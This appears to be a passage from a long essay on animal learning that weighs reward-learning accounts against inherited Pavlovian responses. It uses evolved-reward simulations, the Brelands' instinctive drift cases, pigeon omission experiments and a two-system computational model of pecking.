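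In each of five runs, the prey went through nearly 500 generations and the weight for food became positive. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for predators, which amounts to an inherited fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight for predators and a strong liking for each other's company, and probably relied on the group for safety. The two kinds could coexist. In one run, a sociable lineage was larger at first, but a lineage that kept apart and turned away from predators overtook it. When the researchers gave predators bigger mouths, which made hunting easier, the prey evolved both a stronger fear and a stronger liking for company.

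Kanagawa and Doya also tried a world with pits in place of predators. An agent that fell into a pit lost 10 units of energy, about a third of what it needed for a good chance of breeding. In all five runs where the population survived, the reward weight for the sight of pits became positive. A negative weight would have been the obvious way to protect agents, because the reward had no term for lost energy and they could not learn from the damage itself. The researchers suspect the weight became positive because food tended to collect around the pits and a well-fed agent could survive several falls. An animal may therefore inherit a liking for something dangerous if it is a good sign of something the animal needs.

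These results are the best evidence here that selection can produce a varied set of rewards, including a fear that does not depend on injury. They cannot show that selection would favor rewards over inherited escape movements, because it had no such movements to act on. The prey also had an advantage over real animals because they were born with sensors that responded only to predators.

### How genes could reward a learned concept

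A young vole has no predator sensor. It must learn from patterns of light, sound and smell that the still shape in a tree, the shadow on the grass and the cry overhead can all belong to a hawk. No cells represent hawks until the vole has learned the concept, and which cells come to do so depends on what it has seen and heard, so they may differ even between littermates. Genes therefore cannot contain an instruction to wire those cells to fear, even if fearing hawks would help voles survive. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued on similar grounds that learned concepts are inaccessible to the genome.

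Byrnes and Marblestone's answer is that genes do not have to find the concept, because a crude inborn detector can train a learned one. The vole might inherit a circuit that responds to any dark shape expanding overhead. Other circuits, which receive everything the vole has learned to recognise, try to predict when that detector will respond. Their prediction p changes by

p ← p + α(d − p)

where d is 1 if the detector responds and 0 if it does not. Let α be 0.5. If the detector responds each of the first three times that a certain cry precedes a swooping shape, the prediction after that cry goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The cry now produces a strong prediction before anything swoops. If the vole also inherits a connection from the prediction to fear, it will fear the cry, and eventually the bird sitting quietly in the tree. The genes had to specify the detector, the learning rule and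 the connection to fear, all of which can have fixed places in the brain.

The learned detector must not learn from reward, though. Byrnes gives the example of Ned, a camper who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If a bad experience changed every part of Ned's brain to make a repeat less likely, he might sensibly go camping less. But he might also stop opening his eyes when he hears scuttling, or stop recognising spiders. Byrnes argues that the parts of the brain that perceive things and help to calculate reward therefore need their own training signals.

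This is a good answer for hawks, but it has limits. The crude detector has to respond often enough to train the learned one, and the vole has to survive each time. The learned detector will also come to respond to whatever tends to accompany the crude signal, whether or not it is dangerous. Some outcomes have no crude sign. Byrnes lists "Don't die" among the goals that cannot serve as a reward within a lifetime, since a dead animal cannot learn. The number of surviving grandchildren has no crude sign either. An inherited reward function will therefore consist mostly of detectable things that used to go with survival and reproduction, such as sweetness, warmth and the sight of a large moving object soon after hatching.

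Inherited policies face the pointing problem too. A goose that inherits the movement of pulling with its bill still has to direct it at eggs, and it does so using a crude sign stimulus that other round objects also match. So the problem limits what evolution can write into either a reward function or a policy, and does not favour one explanation over the other.

### Getting a poor singer to practise

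It can be hard to turn an inborn detector's score into a reward, even when the score is right. For example, someone designing a bird's brain would find it hard to solve Byrnes's puzzle about practice with one reward, even if the brain already had a circuit for judging song.

Suppose each attempt at singing is scored from 0 for noise to 1 for a perfect song, and looking for food brings a reward of 0.4 in the time one attempt takes. If the reward for singing is the score, a young bird that averages 0.2 will look for food and an adult that averages 0.9 will sing, which is the wrong way round.

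Reversing the rule makes things worse. If the reward is 1 minus the score, the young bird gets about 0.8 for singing, so it practises. But an attempt that scores 0.3 earns a reward of 0.7, while one that scores 0.1 earns 0.9, so the bird will learn to sing badly.

Byrnes then considers a reward for improvement. If the bird takes 50,000 attempts to get from 0.2 to 0.9, its average gain is 0.000014 per attempt, which is too small a reward to outweigh food. Evolution might instead have made birds want to sing well eventually, as a person might want to get out of debt. This idea faces the pointing problem, and a bird may not be able to have such a thought.

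Hence his two separate signals, which reward better notes in one set of circuits and needed practice in another.

A determined designer might still try to combine the two in one number:

r = (1 − m) + (q − m)

where q is the score of the latest attempt and m is the average of recent ones. With m at 0.2, an average attempt brings 0.8, which beats looking for food. An attempt that scores 0.3 brings 0.9 and an attempt that scores 0.1 brings 0.7, so better notes also earn more. This seems to work, but each attempt also changes the average. Singing 0.1 better adds 0.1 to the reward now and raises the averages used later by a total of 0.1. Since the formula subtracts m twice, the bird eventually loses 0.2. A bird that cares only about the next moment would learn to sing well, but one that gives enough weight to later rewards would learn to keep its average low so that practice goes on paying.

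With two separate signals, the circuits that choose notes never receive the reward for needing practice, so the bird doesn't learn to sing badly to earn it. But the bird then has to inherit two scoring rules and the connections that carry each signal to the right circuits. If those connections were swapped, the same two rewards would teach the bird to sing badly and to stop practising.

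## Trained animals that drift into instinctive acts

Keller and Marian Breland found that an inherited response can replace the trained behavior even when it repeatedly loses a hungry animal its food. On the pure reward view, such a response should fade with training.

The Brelands ran Animal Behavior Enterprises, a company in Hot Springs, Arkansas, that trained animals for zoos, department stores, fairs and television commercials. They were behaviourists, and they rewarded animals with food for doing what they wanted. In 1951 they told other psychologists that this method worked very well outside the laboratory. Ten years later they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales, and were less optimistic about it. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes animals that learned their tasks and then stopped doing them properly.

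### Coins, capsules and a baseball

In the first case, the Brelands tried to train chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half scratched at the platform, as chickens scratch the ground for food, and they scratched more persistently when the Brelands lengthened the wait. About another quarter did something else, such as pecking at spots. The Brelands gave up on getting the chickens to stand still and turned the scratching into an act. A bantam walked out of its compartment, pulled a loop that started a four-note tune, stepped onto a disc and "danced" for 15 seconds at about two scratches a second, then went back inside to eat.

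To get food, the chicken only had to stay on the disc for 15 seconds. It might still make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a working day of about three hours. Scratching didn't lose it any food, since it had to wait anyway.

The Brelands had more trouble with a raccoon they were training to put money in a piggy bank for a display. It was tame, had a good appetite, and soon learned to pick up a coin for food. But when it had to drop the coin into a metal box to get the food, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. With two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. Although this delayed its food, the rubbing got worse over time, and the Brelands had to abandon the display.

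In another exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside, which rolled down a short slide. One or two pecks knocked the capsule off the end to a customer, and a machine then fed the bird. Most chickens learned this quickly. But at least a fifth of them, after knocking out a few capsules, began to grab the capsules, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. This brought no food, and some birds did it with more than half their capsules. The chickens had first learned to peck at capsules that lay still, and the grabbing almost always began only after the capsules started to roll.

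Other chickens played a kind of baseball from inside a cage about four feet long. A hard enough pull on a loop swung a small bat, and if the ball got past the toy fielders to the back fence, food arrived at the far end of the cage. Trained birds pulled the loop and ran to eat when they heard the feeder. When the Brelands took the cage away to photograph the act, the chickens jumped onto the field as soon as the ball moved and chased it, pecking it in every direction and following it onto the floor. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it never brought them food, yet the Brelands had to put the cage back.

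The pigs are the clearest case of drift. Each pig had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for one helping of food. At first it ran for each coin and carried it straight to the bank. Over weeks or months it slowed down. It might still run eagerly to fetch a coin, but on the way back it would drop the coin, root it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands thought it might not be hungry enough, so they made it much hungrier, but the rooting grew stronger. The pig became so slow that it did not earn enough food for the day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

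### How much the cases show

The pigs did the task well for weeks and then got worse, and hunger did not help. This pattern does not fit the simpler causes that usually explain failures of training. An animal that never learned the task would do it badly from the start, and one that had little interest in the food should improve when it gets hungrier.

The Brelands noticed that the intruding acts were all part of how the species gets its food. Chickens scratch the ground before eating and hammer at seed pods and grubs, pigs root, and raccoons rub and "wash" their food, which might take the shell off a crayfish. The Brelands named the pattern instinctive drift and summarized it as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". They thought psychologists had wrongly assumed that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that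 animals can learn any response to any stimulus about equally easily.

Of the five cases called instinctive drift, only the pigs and the raccoon gradually got worse at a task that stayed the same. The chickens trained with capsules changed their behaviour when the capsules began to roll, and those trained with a baseball changed theirs when the cage was removed. Many of the "dancing" chickens never learned to stand still, and the Brelands acknowledged that Skinner's theory of superstition, in which food that arrives by chance strengthens whatever the animal was doing, might explain their behaviour.

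The evidence is also anecdotal. The Brelands picked these examples "more or less at random" from a great many failures, and they do not say how many of the 6,000 animals drifted. They had no comparison group, such as pigs that carried coins for water. The effect of hunger is especially hard to judge, because a pig that works slowly earns less food and so becomes hungrier anyway. They also did not rear any animals to check that the intruding acts were unlearned, and a pig could have found a good deal of food by rooting before it saw a wooden coin.

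Still, these were skilled trainers with a strong reason to make the pigs perform, since their income depended on reliable animals. They also briefly mention that porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to manipulate, and that cats would not leave the feeder. Hamsters in a glass case stopped working after four or five rewards, which does not look much like drift.

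### Rats that chew ball bearings

Boakes, Poli and colleagues (1978), in *A study of misbehavior*, gave rats a task much like the raccoon's. The rats had to get a ball bearing and drop it into a hole to earn food or water. Many were slow to deliver the balls and often tried to chew them first. This confirms the Brelands' main observation in a new species under controlled conditions. However, Boakes and his colleagues detected no effect of hunger on how long the rats took, so the claim that hunger worsens drift has less support than the claim that drift happens.

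A trainer might cause the problem by accident, because someone teaching a rat to carry a ball has to reward its early, clumsy attempts and may reward some chewing along with them. *Algorithmic Shaping and Misbehavior in the Acquisition of Token Deposit by Rats* (1989) made this less likely by having an experimenter record what the rat was doing while a computer program decided whether that earned a reward. Of 15 rats trained this way in two experiments, 13 learned to deposit the balls. They also handled and chewed the balls far more than they needed to, even though doing so earned them less reward.

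The ball-bearing task still mixes two influences, both named in the title of a 1982 paper by Timberlake and two colleagues, *Stimulus and response contingencies in the misbehavior of rats*. The ball signals food because food follows it, but the rat also has to handle the ball to get the food, so some handling is rewarded. To test whether a signal for food can bring out such behaviour on its own, experimenters need a task in which touching the signal never helps the animal get food.

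### Pecks that cancel the food

Pigeons pecking at a lit disc, or key, used to be a textbook example of behaviour learned from its consequences. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key and then gave the pigeon grain whether or not it had pecked. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between the 20th and 40th trials. Reward for pecking cannot explain a bird's first peck, but the grain could have accidentally rewarded later ones, since a pigeon that pecked was usually eating a few seconds afterwards.

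The *omission procedure* removes this possibility by cancelling the food on any trial in which the animal makes the response. The psychologist Fred Sheffield had used it with dogs, withholding food whenever they salivated at the signal for it. One dog, Vicki, went on salivating through 800 trials.

David and Harriet Williams tried the same thing with pigeons in 1969. They lit a key for up to six seconds and then gave the bird grain, unless it had pecked the key. A pigeon that never pecked would have received all of the grain. All ten birds that started under this rule began to peck, and nine of them kept pecking. Other birds, which had first learned to peck for food, pecked slightly less after the rule changed, but some pecking continued for over 1,000 trials. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that only one of the Williamses'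 pigeons got more than 90% of the available food, and that researchers have had similar results with rats and rabbits.

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared two kinds of trial in the same pigeons. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain. When it was white, pecking had no effect, and the experimenters delivered grain as often as the bird was earning it on red trials. Cancelling the grain reduced pecking but did not stop it. In other experiments, the Williamses lit a second key that the pigeons could peck without losing grain, and the birds moved their pecks to that key. Evidently, it was easier for them to learn to avoid a particular key than to stop pecking altogether.

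Researchers dispute how strongly pigeons persist. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), Sanabria and colleagues put 12 pigeons on an omission rule for 17 to 27 sessions. Some of the birds had spent well over 150 sessions pecking at a light that always led to food. The rule "virtually eliminated" pecking in every condition, and the average fell to 1.3 pecks a minute, close to the rate expected if the birds had no special reason to peck.

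Part of the disagreement may come from the procedures. In the Williamses' experiment the first peck turned the light off, whereas Sanabria and colleagues left the light on for a fixed time, so a bird could peck repeatedly on one trial. The two studies therefore need different measures. A pigeon that pecks ten times on one trial makes as many pecks as a pigeon that pecks once on each of ten trials, but it loses one meal instead of ten. Even so, a difference in counting is unlikely to explain why pecking nearly vanished in one laboratory and survived for over 1,000 trials in another. The evidence supports the claim that pigeons can keep pecking even when it loses them food, but not that they generally do.

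### Eating one light and drinking another

Pigeons peck quickly at grain, but they keep their beaks in the water while they drink. If pecking a key were simply an act that reward happened to strengthen, pigeons should peck it the same way whether the reward was grain or water.

In *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers* (1973), Jenkins and Bruce Moore found that how a pigeon responds to a lit key depends on whether the light signals food or water. They filmed pigeons at high speed, measured how hard the birds hit the key, and asked judges to rate the movements. Hungry pigeons that saw the key light up before grain pecked it as they would peck grain. Thirsty pigeons that saw it light up before water made movements like those of drinking. The birds might have been responding only to their strongest need, so Jenkins and Moore also tested pigeons that were both hungry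 and thirsty, with one signal for grain and another for water in random order. Most of these birds made eating movements at the grain signal and drinking movements at the water signal.

Rats also treat a signal differently according to what follows it. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment in which a lighted lever came out of the wall for 15 seconds before each reward, and the rats did not have to touch it to get the reward. They licked and gnawed the lever when the reward was food, but mostly sniffed and pawed it when the reward was pleasurable brain stimulation.

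*Sign-tracking* is approaching and handling the signal for food instead of going to where the food arrives. Whether an animal does this depends on the signal as well as the reward. In another experiment, rats approached a light that came before food, but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicking sound. Unlike a coin or a plastic capsule, a click is not an object that an animal can handle or gnaw.

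An adult pigeon has eaten and drunk thousands of times, so it might have learned its two ways of pecking from their results and then applied them to the key. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested this with chicks that had never picked up food or water for themselves. From the third day after hatching, the experimenters fed them by hand in the dark. During trials, a key lit up for six seconds, in one colour before a reward and in another before no reward. To deliver a reward, the experimenters lifted the chick out and put food or water directly into its beak. If the chick had touched the signal, it got no reward on that trial.

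The four chicks in the food group began pecking at the signal after 11 to 21 pairings. By the fifth session they touched it on 20% to 90% of trials, depending on the chick, and lost the food each time. The four chicks in the water group took longer, and by the fourth session they were weak and sluggish. Woodruff and Starr then left a dish of dry food in their boxes. The chicks soon learned to eat it, and shortly afterwards they began responding to the key. By then they had practised pecking food but not drinking.

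| What the lit key signalled | Pecks at the key | Drinking movements at the key |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 137 | 3 |
| Water | 5 | 142 |

When the chicks received food or water, they only swallowed and made slight restless movements, so their responses to the key were not copies of what they had just done to the reward. Four other chicks, which received sand in the beak, never approached the key that signalled it. Chicks also did not touch the keys when food came at random times, and they responded only briefly when water did.

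The groups were very small, and the person who classified each movement also gave the rewards, so knew which kind of movement to expect. A second observer, who watched some sessions on closed-circuit television, almost always agreed with the classifications. The chicks could probably peck at other things in their boxes, but no peck had brought them food before the experiment. They seem to have inherited one set of movements for food and another for water, and learned only which light to aim them at.

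Woodruff and Starr also report that the chicks in the food group scratched vigorously at the bedding beneath the lit key, though they had never found any food by scratching. This supports the Brelands' belief that their dancing chickens were performing an instinct, and partly makes up for the lack of rearing experiments in the Brelands' report. Nobody seems to have gathered similar evidence for the pig's rooting or the raccoon's rubbing.

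### Walking away from food to reach it

Approaching food is usually useful to an animal. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway in which approaching food always moved it farther away. He tested 40 hungry chicks, starting when they were about five days old, with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. Whenever one of the 20 experimental chicks moved, a machine moved the cup in the same direction and twice as far.

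Suppose the cup is 20 cm in front of the chick. If the chick walks 10 cm towards it, the cup moves 20 cm away, and the gap grows to 30 cm. If the chick walks 20 cm away from the cup, the cup follows it for 40 cm and arrives beside it. So the chick has to walk away from the food to get it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, and they could catch it by walking twice their starting distance from it.

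Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. For half of each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, the walls and everything else the chick could see moved with the cup.

| What moved | Trials on which chicks reached a cup that moved twice as far | Trials on which chicks reached a cup that moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
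| The cup and its surroundings | 22% | 94% |

The experimental chicks kept running after the cup, which drove it away, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the machine off at the end so the cup stayed still, all the groups reached it on at least 96% of trials, so weakness or fear had not kept the experimental chicks from doing better.

Like the Brelands' pigs, the chicks for which only the cup moved all improved at first and then got worse. A piece of shiny tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. The chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. All but one managed this on four trials in a row from the furthest starting point. Then they began to turn towards the cup too early, which sent it away again. By the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved. Some would walk away from the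 cup, pecking at the wall, then suddenly turn and lunge at the cup.

One chick did master the harder version of the task. It faced the side wall with its head up and stepped sideways until the tape was directly in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head in the wrong place and saw the cup, it chased the cup away like the others, though it soon gave up and went back to stepping sideways. It had learned to avoid the sight that set off the chase, but the chase was as strong as ever.

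These chicks had lived in small cages that were dark for most of each hour, so they had walked very little. They had probably walked enough to learn that stepping towards a thing brings it closer, so Hershberger's experiment cannot show that approach is wholly unlearned. But a response learned from a few days of walking around a cage should be fairly easy to unlearn, and 19 of the 20 chicks failed to unlearn approach in a hundred trials.

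### Acts that reward hardly strengthens

In all these cases an unwanted act persists, but trainers can also struggle to get an act they want. The Brelands had great difficulty teaching many species to make sounds for food, and some trouble teaching a cow to kick. They give no details, but Sara Shettleworth measured how readily different acts could be trained in golden hamsters.

In experiments from 1973 and 1975, Shettleworth gave hungry hamsters food for performing one particular action. Hamsters rewarded for digging, rearing up on their hind legs, pressing a bar or scrabbling at a wall with their forepaws soon performed that action much more. Those rewarded for washing their faces, scratching with a hind leg or scent-marking performed it little or no more than before. The test conditions might have been suppressing grooming, because hamsters groom less when they are hungry or in an unfamiliar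 place, and these hamsters were both.

Shettleworth (1978) therefore repeated the test with hamsters that were not hungry and had lived in the same cages for weeks, and found the same pattern, reported in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*. Rearing and scrabbling quickly increased when rewarded with a sunflower seed, while face washing increased little or not at all. Strips of nest paper gave the same results as seeds, so the difference does not depend on the reward being food. Seeds did not directly suppress washing either, because hamsters given free seeds washed their faces as much as hamsters given none.

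The hamsters learned to break off in the middle of a wash to collect a seed, which suggests they had noticed that washing brought the seeds. To test whether they washed too rarely to get much practice, Shettleworth sprayed them with water. This made them wash more, but they still did no better at washing for a reward. In another study, punishment affected face washing and scrabbling more than rearing. A hamster's face washing therefore responds to punishment but hardly to reward, while its scrabbling responds to both.

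Rats show a similar but narrower limit. In *Grooming movements as operants in the rat*, Annable and Wearden (1979) gave rats food for washing their paws, face or body. The rats washed their paws and bodies more when this brought food, but not their faces. Food can therefore strengthen some kinds of grooming.

An animal may also connect an outcome more easily with some signals than with others. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water, and a light flashed and a click sounded whenever the rats licked the spout. Some of the rats later felt sick, and others received electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had been sick avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while the rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

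The update rule for the rat in the corridor does not predict this. If the flavour and the light both start at a value of 0, a reward of −1 follows them, and the learning rate is 0.5, both values fall to −0.5, whether the −1 came from sickness or a shock. The rats needed something besides the size of the punishment to pick out one signal over the other. They may have inherited a tendency to connect sickness with tastes, or they may have learned from earlier meals that tastes are the likelier cause. An experiment with newborn animals could test these explanations.

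## Whether reward learning can explain the drift

The Brelands' pigs carried coins well for weeks, then began rooting at them as pigs root in the ground for food. They kept doing this even though they missed meals as a result. An explanation of drift has to account for why it starts late, why it resembles feeding, and why it persists when it makes the animal lose food.

Calling this "instinctive drift" does not explain it. Breland and Breland concluded that strong instinctive behaviour had trapped their animals, but the only evidence of its strength was that it displaced the trained act. The philosopher G. C. Field had already objected to this kind of reasoning in 1921, according to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's 1972 history of the dispute over instinct. Field argued that an instinct for gregariousness does not explain why cattle herd, just as a faculty for mathematics does not explain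 how someone solves an equation. A better explanation would identify what changes in a pig between its first week of carrying coins and its tenth.

### Rewarded by accident

In 1948 Skinner described an experiment in which he gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Most of them came to repeat some odd movement, such as turning in circles. Skinner called this superstition. If food happens to arrive while a pigeon is turning, the pigeon will turn more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives.

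The Brelands acknowledged that this might explain their dancing chickens. Chickens scratch a lot, so many of them would have been scratching when the feeder went off, and scratching did not delay their food.

Rooting delays a pig's food. Suppose a pig is at the bank with its last coin, and depositing the coin brings food worth 1 on that step. If the pig roots the coin for one step first, the food comes a step later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 rooting is worth 0.9. Both acts gain value because food follows both, but depositing gains more. The pig should therefore root less with more training, but the Brelands' pigs rooted more. The pigs also always deposited a coin just before they ate, so chance rewards should have favoured depositing.

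Accidental reward may not explain even the "superstitious" behavior of Skinner's pigeons. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated his experiment and recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between feedings. Early on, food often arrived while a bird had its head in the feeder opening, so accidental reward should have strengthened that act. Instead, the birds came to peck as feeding time approached. An act that resembled feeding had replaced the one that food had been following, much as it did with the pigs. In the omission procedure, no food follows a peck, so accidental reward can't strengthen pecking there either.

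### A coin worth keeping

Alternatively, the coin may become a conditioned reinforcer. Food has followed it so often that the raccoon likes having it and is reluctant to let it go. This would explain why the trouble doesn't start at once, since the coin gains its appeal during training.

However, the update rule from the rat in the corridor does not make an animal keep a coin. Suppose the raccoon is beside the box with a coin in its paws. If it drops the coin, it will be in front of food worth 1 on the next step, so holding the coin has a value of 0.9. Dropping it gives a reward prediction error of

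0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0,

which is what the raccoon expected. Holding on for another step gives

0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09.

At each step, clutching the coin brings slightly less reward than the raccoon expected, so a raccoon that learned from these errors would let go. Reward learning can explain the clutching only if holding the coin has become rewarding in itself, and not just as a step towards food. This is possible, as people hoard money, and the Brelands described their raccoon as rubbing its coins together "in a most miserly fashion".

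But a liking for coins doesn't explain the rubbing. A raccoon could enjoy having a coin without rubbing it against another one or dipping it into a box. The pigs are even harder to explain this way because they kept dropping their coins and tossing them into the air. The chickens trained with capsules began to grab them only after the capsules started to roll, although a still capsule had been worth the same amount of food. Value is a single number, so it also can't explain why pigeons peck at a light that signals grain and make drinking movements at one that signals water.

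### The act as its own reward

Perhaps pigs enjoy rooting. In 1967 Stephen Glickman and Bernard Schiff proposed that animals find the typical acts of their species rewarding in themselves. If so, a pig that roots its coin is still maximising reward, and the Brelands overlooked some of that reward. The Brelands were surprised that their animals drifted towards acts that took more effort than the trained ones, contrary to what psychologists called the law of least effort. On Glickman and Schiff's view, the animals make the extra effort because the acts are rewarding, just as a person might go for a run because they enjoy it.

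Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, defends a version of this idea from the psychologist David Premack, who held that acts reinforce other acts. A rat presses a lever for the chance to eat, and the pellet matters because it makes eating possible. Killeen lists things people do for their own sake, such as playing golf and reading. Nobody reads a detective story just to reach the end, and being told who did it would spoil the pleasure.

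This explanation could easily become another case of inventing a reward for every behaviour if the only evidence that rooting is rewarding is the rooting itself. Premack's experiments show how to avoid this, because he could predict which act would reward which. Suppose a rat that is free to do as it likes runs in a wheel for 20 minutes a day and drinks for 5. If experimenters then restrict its running and let it earn more by drinking, the rat will drink more than it otherwise would. If they let it run freely but restrict its water, it will run in order to drink. Premack and his colleagues reversed the relation between running and drinking in this way. Later experiments refined the rule. An act works as a reward when the animal is doing less of it than it would if unrestricted, even if the animal rarely does it.

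The same method would work for pigs. Researchers could measure how much a pig roots when it has soil and plenty of time. A pig that carries coins across a hard floor all day probably roots much less than that, so the chance to root should be rewarding. The pig should learn an unrelated act, such as pushing a panel, to get a tray of soil. It should also drift less on days when it has already rooted in a field. Mother rats have passed a similar test by pressing a bar to get pups, which they carried to the nest.

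Even if pigs passed both tests, rooting would have to be rewarding in a rather particular way. In the rat's corridor, food worth 1 gives the starting point a value of 0.81. Suppose the rat can also play at the start, for a reward of ρ on each step. Playing for one step and then going to the food is worth

ρ + 0.9 × 0.81 = ρ + 0.729.

So playing is worthwhile if ρ is more than 0.081, which is less than a tenth of the reward for eating. After one step of play, the rat faces the same choice again, so if playing was worthwhile the first time, it still is, and the rat will play for ever and never eat. If ρ is less than 0.081, the rat will never play. A pig that roots for several minutes and then delivers its coin must therefore find rooting less rewarding the longer it roots, and more rewarding again by the next coin.

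Hunger causes another difficulty. If the rat is hungrier and food is worth 2 to it, playing is worthwhile only if ρ is more than 0.162. Hungrier pigs should therefore root less, unless hunger also makes rooting more enjoyable. The Brelands reported that hungrier pigs rooted more, although Boakes and his colleagues found no such effect in rats.

Killeen can explain some of this. He adapts Timberlake's description of how rats hunt, a chain of acts that runs from travelling and sniffing through grabbing and gnawing to swallowing. In Killeen's view, the chance to perform a later act rewards the earlier ones, and an act can become more attractive because it regularly comes shortly before eating. That would explain why drift takes time and why it consists of feeding movements. It might also explain why rats keep gnawing ball bearings, since they can't swallow them and could get stuck at that point.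 But Killeen also writes that acts which lead no further down the chain weaken and give way to others, yet the pigs rooted wooden coins more and more, although rooting them led no further.

He suggests that misbehaviour may look puzzling only because experimenters have misunderstood the animal's goals. This could well be true of a cat that plays with a mouse. It is less convincing for a pig that goes hungry, but it isn't absurd. Among wild pigs, rooting and eating go together, so evolution could have made rooting rewarding without ever having to keep the reward low enough to stop a pig from starving while it roots at a piece of wood.

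### A signal for food and an inherited response

In the remaining explanation, reward plays a smaller part. Food follows the coin, so the pig learns that the coin predicts food. Pigs inherit a tendency to root things that predict food, so the pig roots the coin whether or not rooting has ever brought it anything.

The Pavlovian explanation fits the behaviour's resemblance to feeding better than the others do. It also explains why the behaviour persists. Losing food can weaken a Pavlovian response only by making the coin a worse predictor of food, and the pigs did eventually deliver their coins and eat, so the coin continued to predict food. If hunger makes signals for food more attractive, as a lack of sodium made the salt lever more attractive, that may explain the Brelands' impression that hungrier pigs rooted more.

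The explanation fits the timing of the drift less well. Most of Brown and Jenkins's pigeons began to peck the lit key within a few dozen trials. Pigs also learn quickly, and they would have carried far more than a few dozen coins in the weeks before they began to drift. Something else must have delayed the rooting or gradually strengthened it.

Dayan and colleagues suggest that Pavlovian responses interfere more with habits than with plans. A pig that is new to the task may carry coins as part of a plan to get food, but after weeks of practice it may carry them out of habit. If Dayan and colleagues are right, the inherited response could stay equally strong throughout and start to override the training only once carrying coins had become a habit. Experimenters could test this by checking, before and after drift begins, whether the pigs still adjust their work when the food changes.

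Changes in the task may also explain the drift. The Brelands began with one coin close to the bank and later required four or five coins from several feet away, so more time passed between picking up a coin and eating. In Timberlake's theory, a pig that expects food very soon gets ready to eat, while one that expects it later searches for it, which pigs do by rooting. The raccoon's rubbing also became much worse when it had to deposit two coins instead of one. However, the pigs kept getting slower over weeks, and the Brelands do not say when they changed the task, so it is hard to know how much of the decline these changes could explain.

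### A model of the pecking pigeon

To simulate the Pavlovian explanation, Lesaint and colleagues took a computer model they had helped develop for rats and applied it almost unchanged to pigeons in the omission procedure. When the light comes on, a simulated pigeon can go to the key, go to the feeder or wander about. At the key, it can peck, which ends the trial without food, or refrain, which brings food.

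The model learns in two ways. A planning system learns what each action leads to and calculates the action's advantage, which here means how its outcome compares with that of the best action available. The best action has an advantage of 0 and worse ones have negative advantages. A second system ignores the situation as a whole and stores a value for each object, such as the key or the feeder. It corrects these values using the reward prediction error. The model then scores each action with a formula much like Dayan and colleagues', except that an object's learned value replaces the inherited push:

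score = (1 − ω) × advantage + ω × value of the object the action engages

The higher an action's score, the more likely the animal is to take it. The value of the key adds no bonus to the score for refraining from pecking. Lesaint and colleagues based this on experiments in which people had difficulty learning to hold still for a reward.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let pecking have an advantage of −1, because it loses the food, and let refraining have an advantage of 0. Refraining then always scores 0. If the key has a value of 0.5 and ω is 0.9, pecking scores

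0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35,

so the pigeon will usually peck. If ω is 0.2, pecking scores

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7,

and the pigeon will usually refrain. The score also depends on how much value the key has at the time:

| Value of the key | Score for pecking if ω = 0.9 | Score for pecking if ω = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.70 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.78 |

Pecking lowers the key's value, because no food follows. With a learning rate of 0.2, seven pecks in a row would reduce it from 0.5 to about 0.105. Pecking then scores slightly less than refraining when ω is 0.9, and the pigeon becomes about as likely to refrain as to peck. But if it refrains, it gets food, and the key's value goes up again. If being about to eat is worth 0.9, one meal raises the key's value to

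0.105 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.105) = 0.264.

Pecking now scores about 0.14, so it is again the more likely action. The pigeon pecks because it has succeeded in getting food. With ω at 0.2, pecking could be the more likely action only if the key's value were above 4, which is impossible when the food is worth 1.

The pigeon fails to maximise its reward even though it learns correctly from reward. Its planning system has learned that pecking cancels the food, and its object system has learned that the light tends to come before food. More training doesn't help because neither system has an error to correct. The pigeon loses food because of the rule that adds an object's value to the score for engaging with it, and experience doesn't change that rule. Lesaint and colleagues point out that if both systems were ordinary reward learners, they would eventually agree on the best policy and the pecking would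 stop.

### What the model reproduced

With ω at 0.9, the simulated pigeons kept pecking and lost almost half of the 50 meals available in each session. With ω at 0.2, they pecked a few times while exploring and then mostly stopped. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that most of the Williamses' pigeons were like the first group, and that Sanabria and colleagues' pigeons were like the second.

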